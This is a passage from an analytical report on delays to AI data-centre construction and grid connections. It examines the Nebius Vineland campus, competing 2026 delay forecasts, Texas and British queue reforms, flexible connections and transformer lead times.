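Weighting by megawatts can change the result substantially. If the phase that has waited 30 months has 550 MW and the other nine have 50 MW each, the estimated shares still waiting become 0.947, 0.892, 0.832 and 0.768. More than three-quarters of the capacity is still waiting at 24 months, and the median wait cannot be estimated.

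The method assumes that phases still under construction have the same prospects as earlier phases did at the same age. That assumption would fail if conditions were getting worse. Olivia Wang, an analyst at the energy research firm Sightline Climate, told Latitude Media that developers had planned the projects due in 2025 two or three years earlier, before the current shortages of labour and equipment, and that projects due in 2026 would probably face more difficulty. If she is right, a curve based largely on older projects will underestimate the wait. Separate curves for each starting year would show whether the wait is getting longer.

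The standard error is also calculated as if phases were independent. Five buildings that depend on one substation are closer to one case than to five, so the true uncertainty is larger than the calculated standard error.

### Cancelled phases

A cancelled phase will never energise, so it can't be treated as one that is still waiting. Suppose the phase recorded as waiting after 20 months was cancelled in month 20. The calculation above would still imply that 59% of phases energise within 24 months, because it would treat the cancelled phase as if it could have energised later at the same rate as the others.

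Treating cancellation as a second possible outcome corrects this. After month 18, 61% of phases are still in progress. One of the four still under observation is cancelled in month 20, which leaves 46% in progress. One of the remaining three energises in month 24, which adds a third of that 46%, or 15 percentage points, to the 39% that had already energised. In total, 54% energise within 24 months, 15% are cancelled and 30% are still in progress (the shares don't add to 100% because of rounding). Deleting the cancelled phase from the data would be worse than either method, because it would raise the share energised to 64%.

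Cancellations appear to be rare so far. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline's database listed only nine cancelled projects in February 2026. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) found one cancellation, of a solar farm, among 136 GW of projects whose developers had cleared the land. SynMax takes this as evidence that land clearing is a highly reliable sign of completion. But its total includes power projects as well as data centres, and any whose land was cleared recently have had little time to be cancelled.

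Knuhtsen and colleagues also describe large operators quietly dropping sites and moving the project elsewhere, which is one reason these operators hold land in several places. A ledger needs a rule for such cases. One option is to mark a phase as dormant after a year without a filing, an equipment order or visible work, and to show the results twice, counting dormant phases first as waiting and then as cancelled.

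The ledger's entries also depend on whose capacity it covers. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Stargate Abilene to 2.1 GW and that Microsoft later partnered with Crusoe on an adjacent 900 MW site. A ledger of OpenAI's capacity would record a cancellation, while a ledger of Texas data centres might record little more than a change of customer.

### The slipping dates in New Jersey

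The promises made about the Nebius campus in Vineland are unusually well documented in public. DataOne, which had never built a data centre in the United States, planned to finish the first 50 MW in four months by using precast concrete and prefabricated parts. The table compares the dates DataOne set in March 2025, as Knuhtsen and colleagues report them, with later estimates.

| Milestone | First promised for | Estimated arrival | Slip |
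|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | July 2025 | Around October 2025 | About 3 months |
| 50 MW | September 2025 | January or February 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| 100 MW | End of 2025 | Not reached by 12 July 2026 | More than 6 months |

The first two arrival dates are SemiAnalysis's estimates, and the last row relies on Epoch AI, which still put the site at 50 MW of IT power in July. SemiAnalysis attributes all three promises to public posts by DataOne's chief executive, which it says Nebius later repeated. The 100 MW promise is less certain than the others because, when Nebius announced the site on 5 March 2025, it gave 100 MW by the end of the year as a target for the whole company. For the site itself, it said only that the first capacity could be complete "as early as summer 2025".

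Each milestone was late for a different reason. The first 25 MW was held up by equipment. An executive leading the development wrote on LinkedIn that late deliveries from a few suppliers had turned four months into six. The next 25 MW was late because installing the electrical and cooling equipment took far longer than putting up the shell. Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider 10 or 11 months for a 50 MW building very fast by the industry's standards, so most of the delay came from an overly ambitious promised schedule.

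SynMax dates the start of construction on the second 50 MW building to 22 January 2026, three weeks after the deadline for the full 100 MW. On 3 June the building had walls and part of a roof, but no cooling equipment.

Power and permits then became a problem. According to Cleanview, DataOne had planned to run the campus on 400 MW of gas engines but switched to 328 MW of Bloom Energy fuel cells, with only about 5 MW coming from the local utility. WHYY's *City of Vineland, N.J. issues stop-work order to parts of data center* reports that the city issued two stop-construction orders, alleging that work on the fuel cells and a liquefied gas tank had begun without approval. In August 2026 Nebius told investors that it expected the switch to have "no significant impact" on the timeline, according to Asianet Newsable's *BE Stock Jumps After NBIS Says Switch To Bloom ‘Significantly Enhanced’*. The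 planning board had held up the second phase amid objections to its noise, water use, emissions and gas storage, but approved it on 17 August, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Dips Premarket*.

Three months later, on 12 November, Nebius said it would deliver only slightly more than half of Microsoft's capacity at Vineland by the end of 2026, and the rest in the second quarter of 2027. Cleanview reports that the original contract required Nebius to deliver the computing in nine tranches during 2025 and 2026. The last tranche is now due up to six months late. If Nebius misses its deadlines and offers no alternative, Microsoft can refuse the late services after a grace period, according to UA.News' *Nebius plans $40 billion AI infrastructure spending in 2027* (2026).

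A Nebius executive blamed the delay on DataOne, which was shutting down its temporary generators sooner than expected while it moved to fuel cells. Nebius has an interest in blaming its developer, but the public record gives the explanation some support. UA.News also reports that New Jersey fined the facility $1.1 million after regulators found violations of federal law. *Nebius Plans $45 Billion AI Infrastructure Spending Despite Microsoft Project Delays* (Jolyen, 2026) ties the fine to gas generators that ran without permits. Power may not have been the only cause. In June, before Nebius reported any problem with the generators, SynMax's model already put the median date for the second building to come online at 11 March 2027. However, Nebius said in August that construction of the building was complete and fitting out was under way.

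### Was the first building running?

All of these slips are measured from promised delivery to estimated delivery, and operation may have started much later. SynMax flew a thermal drone over the campus on 9 March and 3 June 2026 and found the first building's cooling equipment uniformly cold both times. It concluded that the building was not operating, although other trackers listed it as live from October 2025.

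Epoch AI disagrees and estimates that the building became operational in early 2026. It bases this on the presence of enough chillers, DataOne's disclosure of a 50 MW phase and SemiAnalysis's estimate, so its estimate isn't a fully independent check. SemiAnalysis also inferred the delivery of the first 25 MW from the chillers, and neither had direct evidence of load.

SynMax sells drone monitoring, and it makes at least one odd claim, that a 50 MW data centre could give off as much as 170 MW of heat. That would require a PUE of 3.4, whereas Epoch AI assumes 1.4, which would give about 70 MW. But 70 MW would still be easy to detect, so the drone images are good evidence that the building wasn't heavily loaded on those two days. It could still have been energised with few or no computers running.

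By August something on the site was using a lot of power. Thermal footage from the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight showed at least 45 of 62 gas generators running, The Jersey Vindicator reports. The accounts are compatible if DataOne finished installing equipment in the winter and the computers began drawing substantial power only after 3 June. In that case the first 25 MW began operating at least ten months after the July 2025 date, although DataOne delivered it only about three months late. In the ledger, the winter dates belong under "equipment installed", and "operating" should stay blank for now.

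Trackers that skip this distinction can contradict themselves. Cleanview lists the first phase in its project database as 100 MW that became operational in 2025, but in its description of the campus it reports that only the building is complete and the on-site generation isn't yet operational.

### "Half of 2026 capacity"

Sightline Climate concluded that 30–50% of the data-centre capacity due to come online in 2026 was unlikely to arrive before the end of the year. The best-known claim about delays in 2026, that half of the US capacity planned for the year would be late or cancelled, is a broader version of this finding. *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) describes a database of 777 data centres larger than 50 MW, announced worldwide since 2024 and totalling 190 GW. In February 2026, about 140 of these projects, with at least 16 GW, were due to come online during the year. About 5 GW of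 this was under construction, and 11 GW had been announced but had no visible construction.

The estimate is a judgement, and it is hard to reconcile with the figures behind it. Sightline gives typical construction times of 12 to 18 months. With ten months left in the year, none of the 11 GW could finish on time on a typical schedule, so 69% of the capacity would be late. Axios notes that the report allowed for some of it to arrive on time, but only with dramatic acceleration. Sightline must have expected much of the 11 GW to be built unusually fast, or to be further along than its data showed.

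Sightline based the forecast partly on its record for 2025, which it has published in two versions, one measuring delayed capacity and the other counting delayed projects. Wang's page says that 26% of expected capacity slipped and that another 10% of projects moved their opening dates without much notice. A press release by Sightline Climate (2026) also gives the 26% as a share of capacity. But the report itself, as quoted in OK Energy Today's *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (2026), says that 110 projects were due in 2025 and that "26% of them are delayed". Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) also counts projects.

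Both versions therefore come from Sightline, and they would match only if late projects were the same average size as punctual ones. The version that counts projects is safer because it has a stated denominator. It implies about 29 late projects, plus about 11 that quietly changed their dates. Applying 26% to the gigawatts due in 2026 would require knowing the size of the late projects, which Sightline's summaries don't give.

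The finding changed as other outlets reported it. Bloomberg published a version for the United States on 1 April 2026, with about 12 GW due that year and about 5 GW under construction. Later articles changed "delayed" to "delayed or canceled", although Sightline had counted only nine cancellations among all the projects it tracked. TechSpot (2026) applied the 30–50% range to the United States alone and reported that 16 GW showed no sign of progress, compared with Sightline's figure of 11 GW.

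Some old figures were also reported as new. Sightline renamed itself Currence in June, and in July Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported a recent Currence outlook with the same 777 projects, 16 GW and 5 GW as in February. This should not count as a mid-year update or a second source. When announcing the new name in *The IPO boom is back, baby!*, the company's founders, Zou and Taylor, made a separate claim that roughly half of announced US capacity will never be built. That is a forecast of eventual cancellation, and it could be right even if capacity arrives on time in 2026.

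Bloomberg also reported, according to CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026), that only 6.3 GW of the 21.5 GW announced for 2027 was under construction. This is weaker evidence of delay than the 2026 figure, because a project with a 12-month schedule that had not started by April 2026 could start as late as that December and still open in 2027.

### SemiAnalysis's reply

Knuhtsen and colleagues dispute the claim, arguing that Sightline's data cover mainly large, publicly announced projects, many from inexperienced developers, and miss much of what is being built. Using a model they trained on satellite images, they estimate that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction in their own buildings, not counting projects by outside developers.

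This is a serious objection to Sightline's coverage, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Sightline's 5 GW is the capacity under construction that was due in 2026. SemiAnalysis doesn't say whether its figure excludes buildings due in 2027 or later. A large campus can be under construction for years, so including those later buildings could account for much of the gap.

SemiAnalysis also argues that the announced projects were never going to open in 2026. Its model has such projects opening in 2028 or later, because many lack financing, grid studies or equipment orders. Over six months, its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% for the hyperscalers' own buildings and by less than 5% for colocation, where a landlord rents space to other companies.

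Small revisions show that SemiAnalysis was not surprised, but projects may still have been late. Suppose developers announce 10 GW for 2026, an analyst expects only 6 GW of it that year, and 6 GW arrives. The forecast was correct and needed no revision, yet 40% of the announced capacity was late. Forecast totals can also stay steady because a delay at one site offsets early completion at another. An unchanged forecast may also be wrong, and the error will show only when someone compares it with the result.

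The two firms agree on more than their argument suggests. SemiAnalysis maintains that the announced projects belong in 2028, which would mean they miss their 2026 dates, as Sightline predicted. Both also say that delays are worse among newer developers. SemiAnalysis is clearly right that missed announcements are a poor measure of how much computing capacity the industry has lost, since much of the announced capacity was never likely to exist in 2026. Sightline's own data support this. Axios reports that a record of nearly 6 GW came online worldwide in 2025. If half of the 16 GW due in 2026 slipped, the remaining 8 GW would still exceed that record by a third.

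### What had happened by the autumn

Other tallies have produced similar headlines but measure different things. SynMax estimated that about 40% of AI data-centre construction sites might be late, and the Financial Times reported that projects for Microsoft and OpenAI would miss their dates by more than three months. The companies denied this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. SynMax's dates for individual sites are imprecise. In March it gave 24 December 2025 as the earliest feasible date for the first New Jersey building, but in June it changed that to 4 July 2025 and gave a latest date almost two years after that.

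*Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) cites a Data Center Watch count of 75 projects, worth an estimated $130 billion, blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. Some of those projects may never have been scheduled to open in 2026.

| Source | What it counts | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, February 2026 | Capacity due worldwide in 2026, from projects over 50 MW announced since 2024 | 30–50% unlikely to arrive in 2026 |
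| SynMax, via Tom's Hardware | AI data-centre construction sites | About 40% at risk of delay |
| Data Center Watch, via Denning | Projects blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026 | 75 projects, $130 billion |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues, June 2026 | Six-month change in their own forecast for North America at the end of 2026 | About 1% for hyperscalers, under 5% for colocation |

These percentages can't be averaged or used to check one another. Evidence from individual companies is more direct, but it covers only a few of them. Nebius's November announcement confirms that capacity expected in 2026 was still being delayed late in the year. CNA's *Nebius pares back 2026 revenue forecast on capacity delays, shares slump* (2026) reports that some of the company's third-party capacity moved to the first half of 2027, although the contracts remained in place, and that Nebius expected to reach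 its target of more than $7 billion in annualised revenue about two months late. Jolyen also relays a Bloomberg report that Microsoft was increasing its oversight of Nebius, IREN and Nscale, which all supply it with AI computing, after delays in construction and power.

CoreWeave had a better year than Nebius. SemiAnalysis had predicted that CoreWeave would end 2026 with 1.7 GW of active power, matching the company's guidance. CoreWeave had 1.5 GW by the end of June and raised its revenue forecast in November. The contrast fits SemiAnalysis's view that real delays are specific to particular sites. But two neoclouds are too few to establish an industry-wide rate of delay, and revenue also depends on prices and how quickly customers start paying.

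Large, experienced companies were late too. Aterio's *U.S. AI data center development reaccelerates in January* (2026), which uses satellite images, found a delay in the fourth quarter at Project Rainier, Amazon's AI campus. Among OpenAI's Stargate sites, Abilene is nearly finished, while the Shackelford County campus had no operating capacity in April and Epoch AI did not expect it to be complete until the end of 2028. However, a distant completion date is not evidence of delay without the first promised date for each phase to compare it with.

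The autumn evidence supports the claim that delays continued, but with four weeks of 2026 left, it can't show whether they affected 30%, 50% or some other share of capacity. A fair test of Sightline's forecast would use its February list of about 140 projects unchanged and count how many of the 16 GW were energised by 31 December. The forecast would hold if the total was between 8 and 11.2 GW. A test of SemiAnalysis's forecast would instead compare total North American capacity on that date with the total six months or a year earlier. Both forecasts could hold, because capacity that isn't on Sightline's list still counts towards SemiAnalysis's total.

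## Waiting times for a grid connection

A developer can finish a building years before the grid can supply it. The usual measure of this wait is connection lead time, the time from a stated starting event to energisation at a stated number of megawatts. Published figures often omit the starting event or the number of megawatts, although either can change the lead time by years.

### From application to full load

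ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) describes how a large load connects in Texas under rules that took effect on 15 December 2025. The developer first sends a request to the local transmission utility, which owns the high-voltage lines. The request gives the site's peak demand, the date the developer wants power and a schedule for raising demand in steps. The utility informs ERCOT, and together they decide which studies to run and which other planned loads to include in them.

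The utility then models the grid with the new load attached. These studies test whether any equipment would overload, whether the grid would stay stable after a fault and whether protective devices could handle a short circuit. ERCOT has 10 business days to comment on the preliminary report, or 30 if it extends the deadline, and another 10 to decide on the final one. Its reviews should take no more than 40 business days, or about eight weeks. These limits don't cover the time the utility needs to run the studies, and ERCOT often has to wait for the utility to answer questions.

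Utilities sometimes have to repeat a study because a neighbouring project has advanced far enough to need a share of the same lines, and the earlier results may no longer hold. In the presentation *ERCOT Update*, ERCOT's chief executive told Texas senators that new requests repeatedly pull a project back into study, which can add years (Vegas, 2026).

Once ERCOT approves the studies, the developer has 180 days to sign the agreements, provide financial security and tell the utility to start building. The utility generally waits for these steps before it begins work on a substation, new lines or upgrades elsewhere on the grid. Transformers and other equipment can then take a long time to arrive. If the upgrades won't be ready by the requested date, the schedule caps the site's demand until they are.

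Before a site is energised, ERCOT adds the load to its control-room model and checks that the site is sending accurate readings. It also simulates brief voltage dips, because data centres tend to disconnect during them, and the sudden loss of a large load can destabilise the grid. If a site fails this simulation in a way that threatens the grid, ERCOT may still let the site energise, provided that ERCOT can curtail its demand.

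A customer may receive only part of its contracted power when it is first energised. As each upgrade enters service, the utility needs ERCOT's written approval before the customer can draw more. In August 2026 Utility Dive reported that 17 large loads, mostly data centres, had passed every step except the final approval to energise. They would take about five years to reach their combined peak demand of about 6.6 GW. If they ramped up evenly, they would add about 1.3 GW in the first year.

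### When the clock starts and stops

In a hypothetical 200 MW phase, the developer sends its first request in January 2024, completes the application in July 2024 and signs the connection agreement in July 2025. The utility energises 50 MW in January 2027 and the full 200 MW a year later, but it can curtail all of this power until it finishes the last upgrade in July 2029. The table shows the lead time in months for each combination of start and end.

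| Clock starts at | First 50 MW, non-firm | Full 200 MW, non-firm | Full 200 MW, firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 36 | 48 | 66 |
| Complete application | 30 | 42 | 60 |
| Signed agreement | 18 | 30 | 48 |

A developer complaining about the grid could quote 66 months, and the utility could answer with 18. Both figures would be accurate.

The best single figure to record is the 60 months from the complete application to full firm power. Counting from the first request could include delays that are the developer's responsibility, because that request may lack information the utility needs to start work. Counting from the signed agreement would leave out the studies, including any repeats. An observer should also record when the first 50 MW arrives, because that determines when the first computers can run. If the date of the complete application isn't public, the observer can count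 from the earliest documented step, as long as the record says which step that is.

The measured wait should end at energisation, not when the site reaches full load. If the utility provides 200 MW on time but the chips arrive a year late, metered demand will stay low for reasons unrelated to the grid. The survival estimate described earlier should also include phases that are still waiting.

Lead time also includes time that the customer chose to wait. A developer might apply in 2026 for power in 2030 because its building won't be ready sooner. If the utility delivers in 2030, the lead time is four years, but the grid hasn't delayed the project. The ledger needs to include the requested date as well, because the gap between that date and energisation is better evidence of a grid bottleneck than the lead time alone.

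Some projects don't have an obvious starting date. Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), a consultation by the energy regulator for Great Britain, found that at least 9 GW of projects in the transmission queue switched from batteries to data centres between May 2024 and August 2025. The wait for these projects could start at the battery application or at the change of use. Using only the later date would leave out the time already spent in the queue, while using only the earlier one would include years when nobody was planning a data centre there.

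### Queues, new loads and new power plants

The size of a queue is a poor guide to how long a project will wait. Dividing the queue's size by the megawatts that leave it each year gives the average time a megawatt waits if the queue's size is steady, but Ofgem reports that Britain's queue for new demand grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, or by about 12 GW a month. Even in a steady queue, this calculation would not give the wait for projects that connect, because it also counts those that withdraw.

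Some 315 data centres accounted for about 73 GW of Britain's queue, more than the whole country's peak demand of 45 GW. Ofgem considers many of these projects speculative, meaning they lack a credible customer or a developer able to complete them. Joining the queue costs little, and land with planning permission and a grid connection is worth much more than land without them. A developer can hold places for several sites and make a good return by selling just one.

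The 40 data centres of 500 MW or more account for 43% of the 73 GW data-centre queue and average 785 MW each. If ten projects of that size withdrew, the queue would shrink by almost 8 GW, or 11%, without any new connections. Mondaq's *The New Race For Power* cites a survey by Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) that found 71 data centres, totalling about 20 GW, whose owners had made a financial commitment and a final investment decision. That 20 GW is a better guide to serious demand than the full queue, but it doesn't measure waiting times.

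Waiting times for power plants are often wrongly applied to data centres. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reports a median of five years from connection request to commercial operation for US power plants and storage projects completed in 2025. This includes construction time and excludes projects that withdrew. Power plants feed electricity into the grid, and they usually go through different studies and a separate queue from data centres. The median can still help to forecast when a region will have more electricity.

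The claim that data centres in Northern Virginia wait seven years for a grid connection comes from Dominion Energy, the area's main utility. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that, according to Dominion, new data centres needing more than 100 MW could wait up to seven years. This was the utility's upper estimate for large new loads in its own territory, not a median of completed connections, and it can't be applied to smaller sites or other states.

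The trade body techUK similarly claims waits of up to eight years in Britain, in Wired-Gov's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms* (2026). This is also an upper figure, from an organisation whose members want faster connections. The five-, seven- and eight-year figures cannot be compared as national averages, because only the five-year figure is a median and it concerns power plants.

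### Deposits and shrinking queues

Regulators are now making it more expensive to hold a place in a queue. In March 2026 Texas's Public Utility Commission proposed requiring developers to prove site control and provide security of $50,000 per MW, or $25 million for a 500 MW campus. According to Vegas, 20% would be refundable at first but would become a non-refundable fee once the developer signed the full connection agreement. A draft standard contract followed in November. According to National Law Review, the customer would pay the full cost of its connection facilities, and ERCOT could reallocate the customer's capacity in specified circumstances. Comments on the draft are due by 14 December.

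Ofgem has proposed a much larger fee of £237,500 to £712,500 per MW for data centres above 40 MW. The range is 2.5% to 7.5% of an average construction cost of £9.5 million per MW. Developers would have to secure the fee from when they accept a connection offer and would get it back at energisation. They would also have to show evidence of a likely customer, orders for electrical equipment with long lead times, and the financial and technical ability to finish the project. A 500 MW project would have to secure at least £119 million, so the fee could quickly remove many requests.

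Requiring a deposit for connection requests might shrink the queue without shortening the wait for the remaining projects. Suppose a region has 60 GW of requests, of which 10 GW are serious, and all the serious projects need a transmission line that will open in 2031. If a deposit drives out the other 50 GW, the queue shrinks by 83%, but the serious projects still have to wait until 2031. Connections speed up only if the departures free capacity on existing lines or make some planned upgrades unnecessary.

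Britain's wider connection reforms, which have mostly affected power plants and batteries, suggest that both outcomes are possible. Ofgem says that about 7.8 GW of projects are now scheduled to connect an average of six years earlier, though the projects have yet to meet those dates. But Anthony at GridteamAI (2026) reports in a newsletter for contractors, *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip*, that 210 of 340 projects with protected connection dates would have to change their date or their connection point. During the reforms, the queue fell from more than 700 GW to 283 GW.

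New rules can shorten the measured wait even if no project receives power sooner. If a utility starts counting from the deposit instead of the application, its figures no longer include the time between the two. The average may also fall because the slowest projects have left the queue. To measure whether a deposit rule has helped, an analyst would compare similar projects from before and after the rule, measuring each wait from the same event and for the same kind of service.

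### Texas's Batch Zero

Texas has also changed how it studies projects. Under Batch Zero, its first joint study, ERCOT assesses all eligible large loads at once and divides the available grid capacity among them. This is meant to end the cycle in which each new request can invalidate the studies of others. ERCOT (2026) set out the rules in June:

- **Base load** covers projects with sufficiently complete earlier studies, which keep the capacity that those studies allocated.
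- **Studied load** covers projects that are partly through the process. Each may receive all of the capacity it requested, part of it, or none until a later batch.
- **Excluded load** has to wait for a future study.

ERCOT originally planned to classify projects by 7 August 2026 and tell developers in spring 2027 how much capacity each would receive. Developers would then have until June 2027 to provide financial security and prove site control. ERCOT would publish the final transmission plan in autumn 2027. Even on that timetable, a developer that met the July 2026 deadline for documents would have waited about nine months for its allocation, and some would then have had to wait for new transmission lines.

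Applications for the following study, Batch 1, were due to open in summer 2027. Developers whose requests ERCOT conditionally excluded from Batch Zero in September may have to apply again. If a developer first asked for power in mid-2025 and enters Batch 1 in mid-2027, counting from the batch application would leave out two years of its wait. The ledger should record both the original request date and the batch application date.

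### The Texas pause

Governor Greg Abbott interrupted this process on 3 August 2026, when he told ERCOT to verify data-centre projects before advancing them. In its *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026), issued the same day, ERCOT dropped its 7 August classification date. It also began the pause on energisation approvals mentioned earlier. By late August, an ERCOT executive had told regulators that the study would miss its 9 April 2027 deadline, and he could not yet give a new date.

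The 17 loads that lacked only the final approval were now waiting for political rather than engineering reasons. By 4 December the pause had lasted four months. An observer should include those months in the lead time, because the customers did wait, but record them separately. Otherwise Texas utilities will appear to have become slower at building substations.

The audit asks more than 250 questions on topics such as energy, water and tax breaks. On 3 December, KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that 95% of the projects had responded. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to the Public Utility Commission on 17 December. It had also asked developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers, but only six had said they were willing. ERCOT intends to publish those answers in January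 and won't list the projects that declined. Six volunteers can't represent hundreds of projects, so the aggregate report will probably be more useful than the individual answers.

The audit also covers sites of 25 MW and above, including medium-sized ones that large-load figures omit. Utility Dive gives an April count of 157 medium-sized data centres and cryptocurrency facilities with almost 8.8 GW of planned demand. That is nearly as much as the large-load demand ERCOT had approved to energise, so a developer that builds several 70 MW sites could keep substantial capacity out of the usual statistics.

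Connections may not restart when the audit ends. Abbott lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep data-centre approvals paused until legislators passed new laws, according to KETR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026).

### The federal orders of June 2026

On 18 June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, ordered six grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large loads. The six are PJM, whose territory includes Virginia, and the operators for California, New York, New England, the Midwest and the southern Plains (FERC, 2026). ERCOT is not among them. Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that the orders don't themselves change any operator's tariff (its official terms of service).

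The operators had until 17 August to respond, though Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection To Revise Tariff To Expedite Data Center Development* says PJM could ask for a delay of up to 90 days to develop its own proposal. The effect on connection dates will depend on how much of the wait the resulting rules address.

FERC believes that operators should be able to complete transmission studies for large loads in 60 to 90 days, according to National Law Review's *FERC “Show Cause Orders” Seek to Accelerate Large Load Interconnections* (2026). That target covers only the study. If a study now takes a year and the construction that follows takes four, cutting the study to three months would shorten it by 75% but shorten the total wait by only 15%, from 60 months to 51.

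The orders also define a large load differently. According to National Law Review's *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection*, the definition sets a threshold of 50 MW for a new customer connecting above 69 kilovolts and excludes loads that share a site with a power plant. A 60 MW data centre could therefore be a large load in Virginia but not in Texas. Comparing states requires a common threshold or data for individual projects.

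### Loughton and Dublin

In September 2025 the neocloud Nscale announced an AI campus in Loughton, north-east of London, with 50 MW of capacity, expandable to 90 MW. According to RCR Wireless' *Nscale outlines major UK AI infra commitment with partners* (2025), Microsoft was to use 23,040 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs there from the first quarter of 2027. At 142 kW per rack, those GPUs would draw about 45 MW, so the project would need almost all of its first 50 MW from the start.

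Microsoft withdrew in October 2026. Business Standard's *Microsoft exits Nscale data centre deal in UK amid power delays*, a Reuters story, cites a Telegraph report that grid officials had told Nscale not to expect power until the 2030s. ITPro's *Microsoft pulls plug on Essex data center development over power supply* gives the early to mid-2030s and names UK Power Networks, the local network company, as the source of the warning. A connection in January 2030 would be 33 months late, counting from the end of the quarter first promised, and one in 2035 would be about eight years late.

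These are schedule delays, not connection lead times, since the reports don't say when Nscale applied. The new date is also second-hand, and the Telegraph did not say why Microsoft left. But Nscale acknowledged a connection problem, blaming an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue", and said it was looking for alternative power. If it finds another supply, computers could start running in Loughton well before the site is connected to the grid.

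EirGrid, Ireland's grid operator, had stopped accepting new data-centre applications for Dublin until 2028, according to Capacity Media's *Microsoft ditches more AI data centre leases as spending bubble looms* (March 2025). A developer that wanted to apply that month would have had to wait at least 33 months to join the queue. Lead times measured from the application date leave out this delay, so Dublin's could look stable while the real wait was growing. In areas closed to applications, an observer should record when the closure began and the earliest date a developer can apply.

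### Flexible connections

A firm connection has to supply a data centre's full power even in the few hours each year when the grid is under the most strain, so the data centre may have to wait for upgrades needed only for those hours. With a flexible connection, it can start sooner if it agrees to draw less power from the grid at those times, either by slowing its computers or by switching to batteries or generators.

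*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris et al., Duke University, 2025) estimates how much demand US grids could accept on these terms. It uses hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 areas that together account for about 95% of the country's peak demand. For each area, it calculates the largest constant load the grid could add if the new customers cut their consumption whenever total demand would otherwise exceed its usual seasonal peak.

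| Average cut in the new loads' annual energy use | New load the grids could accept |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 98 GW |
| 1% | 126 GW |

Cutting a site's annual electricity use by 0.25% is equivalent to switching it off for about 22 hours, though most cuts would be partial and spread over more hours. If the grid already has room for the load during the rest of the year, the customer may not need to wait for new power plants.

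The study did not measure how much sooner any site would receive power. It also left out limits on individual transmission lines, which may be what delays a site such as Loughton. A grid can have ample spare capacity overall and still be unable to deliver another 50 MW to one substation. The national totals therefore support the general case for flexibility, but a developer needs a local study to find out how often its own site would have to cut its power use.

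Under Batch Zero, a new option in Texas lets a customer use part of the grid before the utility finishes the upgrades if the customer allows ERCOT to reduce its demand automatically when nearby lines are congested. A customer with its own generation can instead limit how much it takes from the grid. For example, a 300 MW campus with 200 MW of reliable on-site power might need a connection of only 100 MW. The ledger should then record 100 MW of grid power and list the generators separately.

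Other grids are also moving towards connections that limit when or how much power a customer can draw. FERC has ordered PJM to offer three new services to customers that can limit their use of the grid, and has proposed them as a model for the other five operators. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) lists them as interim non-firm service, firm service for a contracted amount of demand, and non-firm service for a contracted amount. In Britain, Ofgem's June 2026 proposals include non-firm and phased connections, according to Mondaq's *Ofgem's Demand Connection Queue Reform*. UK Power Networks says it can already offer capacity that rises over time, limits that it manages in real time, and capacity that varies with a customer's pattern of use.

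As flexible connections become more common, averaging their waiting times with those for firm connections will make the grid look faster than it is. Suppose ten sites in one year all wait 60 months for firm power. The next year, five similar sites wait 60 months for firm power and five accept flexible connections after 30. The average falls to 45 months, although a customer that needs firm power still waits 60. Separate averages would show a new flexible option at 30 months and no change in the wait for firm power.

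For each flexible connection, the record should give the firm and non-firm megawatts, any limit on the hours of curtailment and the date when the full amount becomes firm. These details also affect how many computers the site can run. A phase with 100 MW energised, of which 40 MW is firm, and a peak PUE of 1.25 can support 80 MW of IT power in most hours, but only 32 MW during the deepest curtailment unless batteries or generators make up the difference.

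## Equipment orders and on-site power

A data centre with a signed connection agreement cannot draw power until the utility and the site have the equipment to carry it. The main items are large transformers, switchgear and the high-voltage circuit breakers that disconnect the site within a fraction of a second if a fault occurs. Each phase of a data centre needs all three, so it cannot be energised until the last one arrives. If the transformer takes 30 months, the breakers 24 and the switchgear 14, getting the switchgear in six months would not bring that date forward.

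Transformers are often the slowest equipment to arrive, because manufacturers build large ones to order for a particular substation. The International Energy Agency's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025) put the wait for a large one at up to four years. The research firm Wood Mackenzie estimated an average wait of 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, and 144 weeks for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid. These figures are more than a year old, so they are a baseline rather than current delivery times. With a 128-week wait, a utility that ordered a transformer in December 2026 would receive it around the middle of 2029.

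There has been little sign of relief since then. GE Vernova makes transformers and switchgear as well as gas turbines. It expects prices for its electrical-equipment orders to rise by a high single-digit percentage in 2026, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026). In February the company finished buying the transformer maker Prolec, but it expects investment in Prolec's factories to raise output materially only in 2028.

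A site's existing transformers can also fail. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that an exploding transformer contributed to the delays at Core Scientific's campus in Denton. An owner without a spare has to order a replacement and wait the current lead time.

### New buyers and buyers with a slot

A quoted lead time is the wait for a customer who orders today. Many customers wait less because they paid earlier to reserve a place, or slot, in the factory's schedule. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that in July 2026 GE Vernova was taking reservations for gas turbines for delivery in 2031. By December it was selling slots for 2030 and 2031 and several for 2032, so a new customer faced a wait of roughly three to six years.

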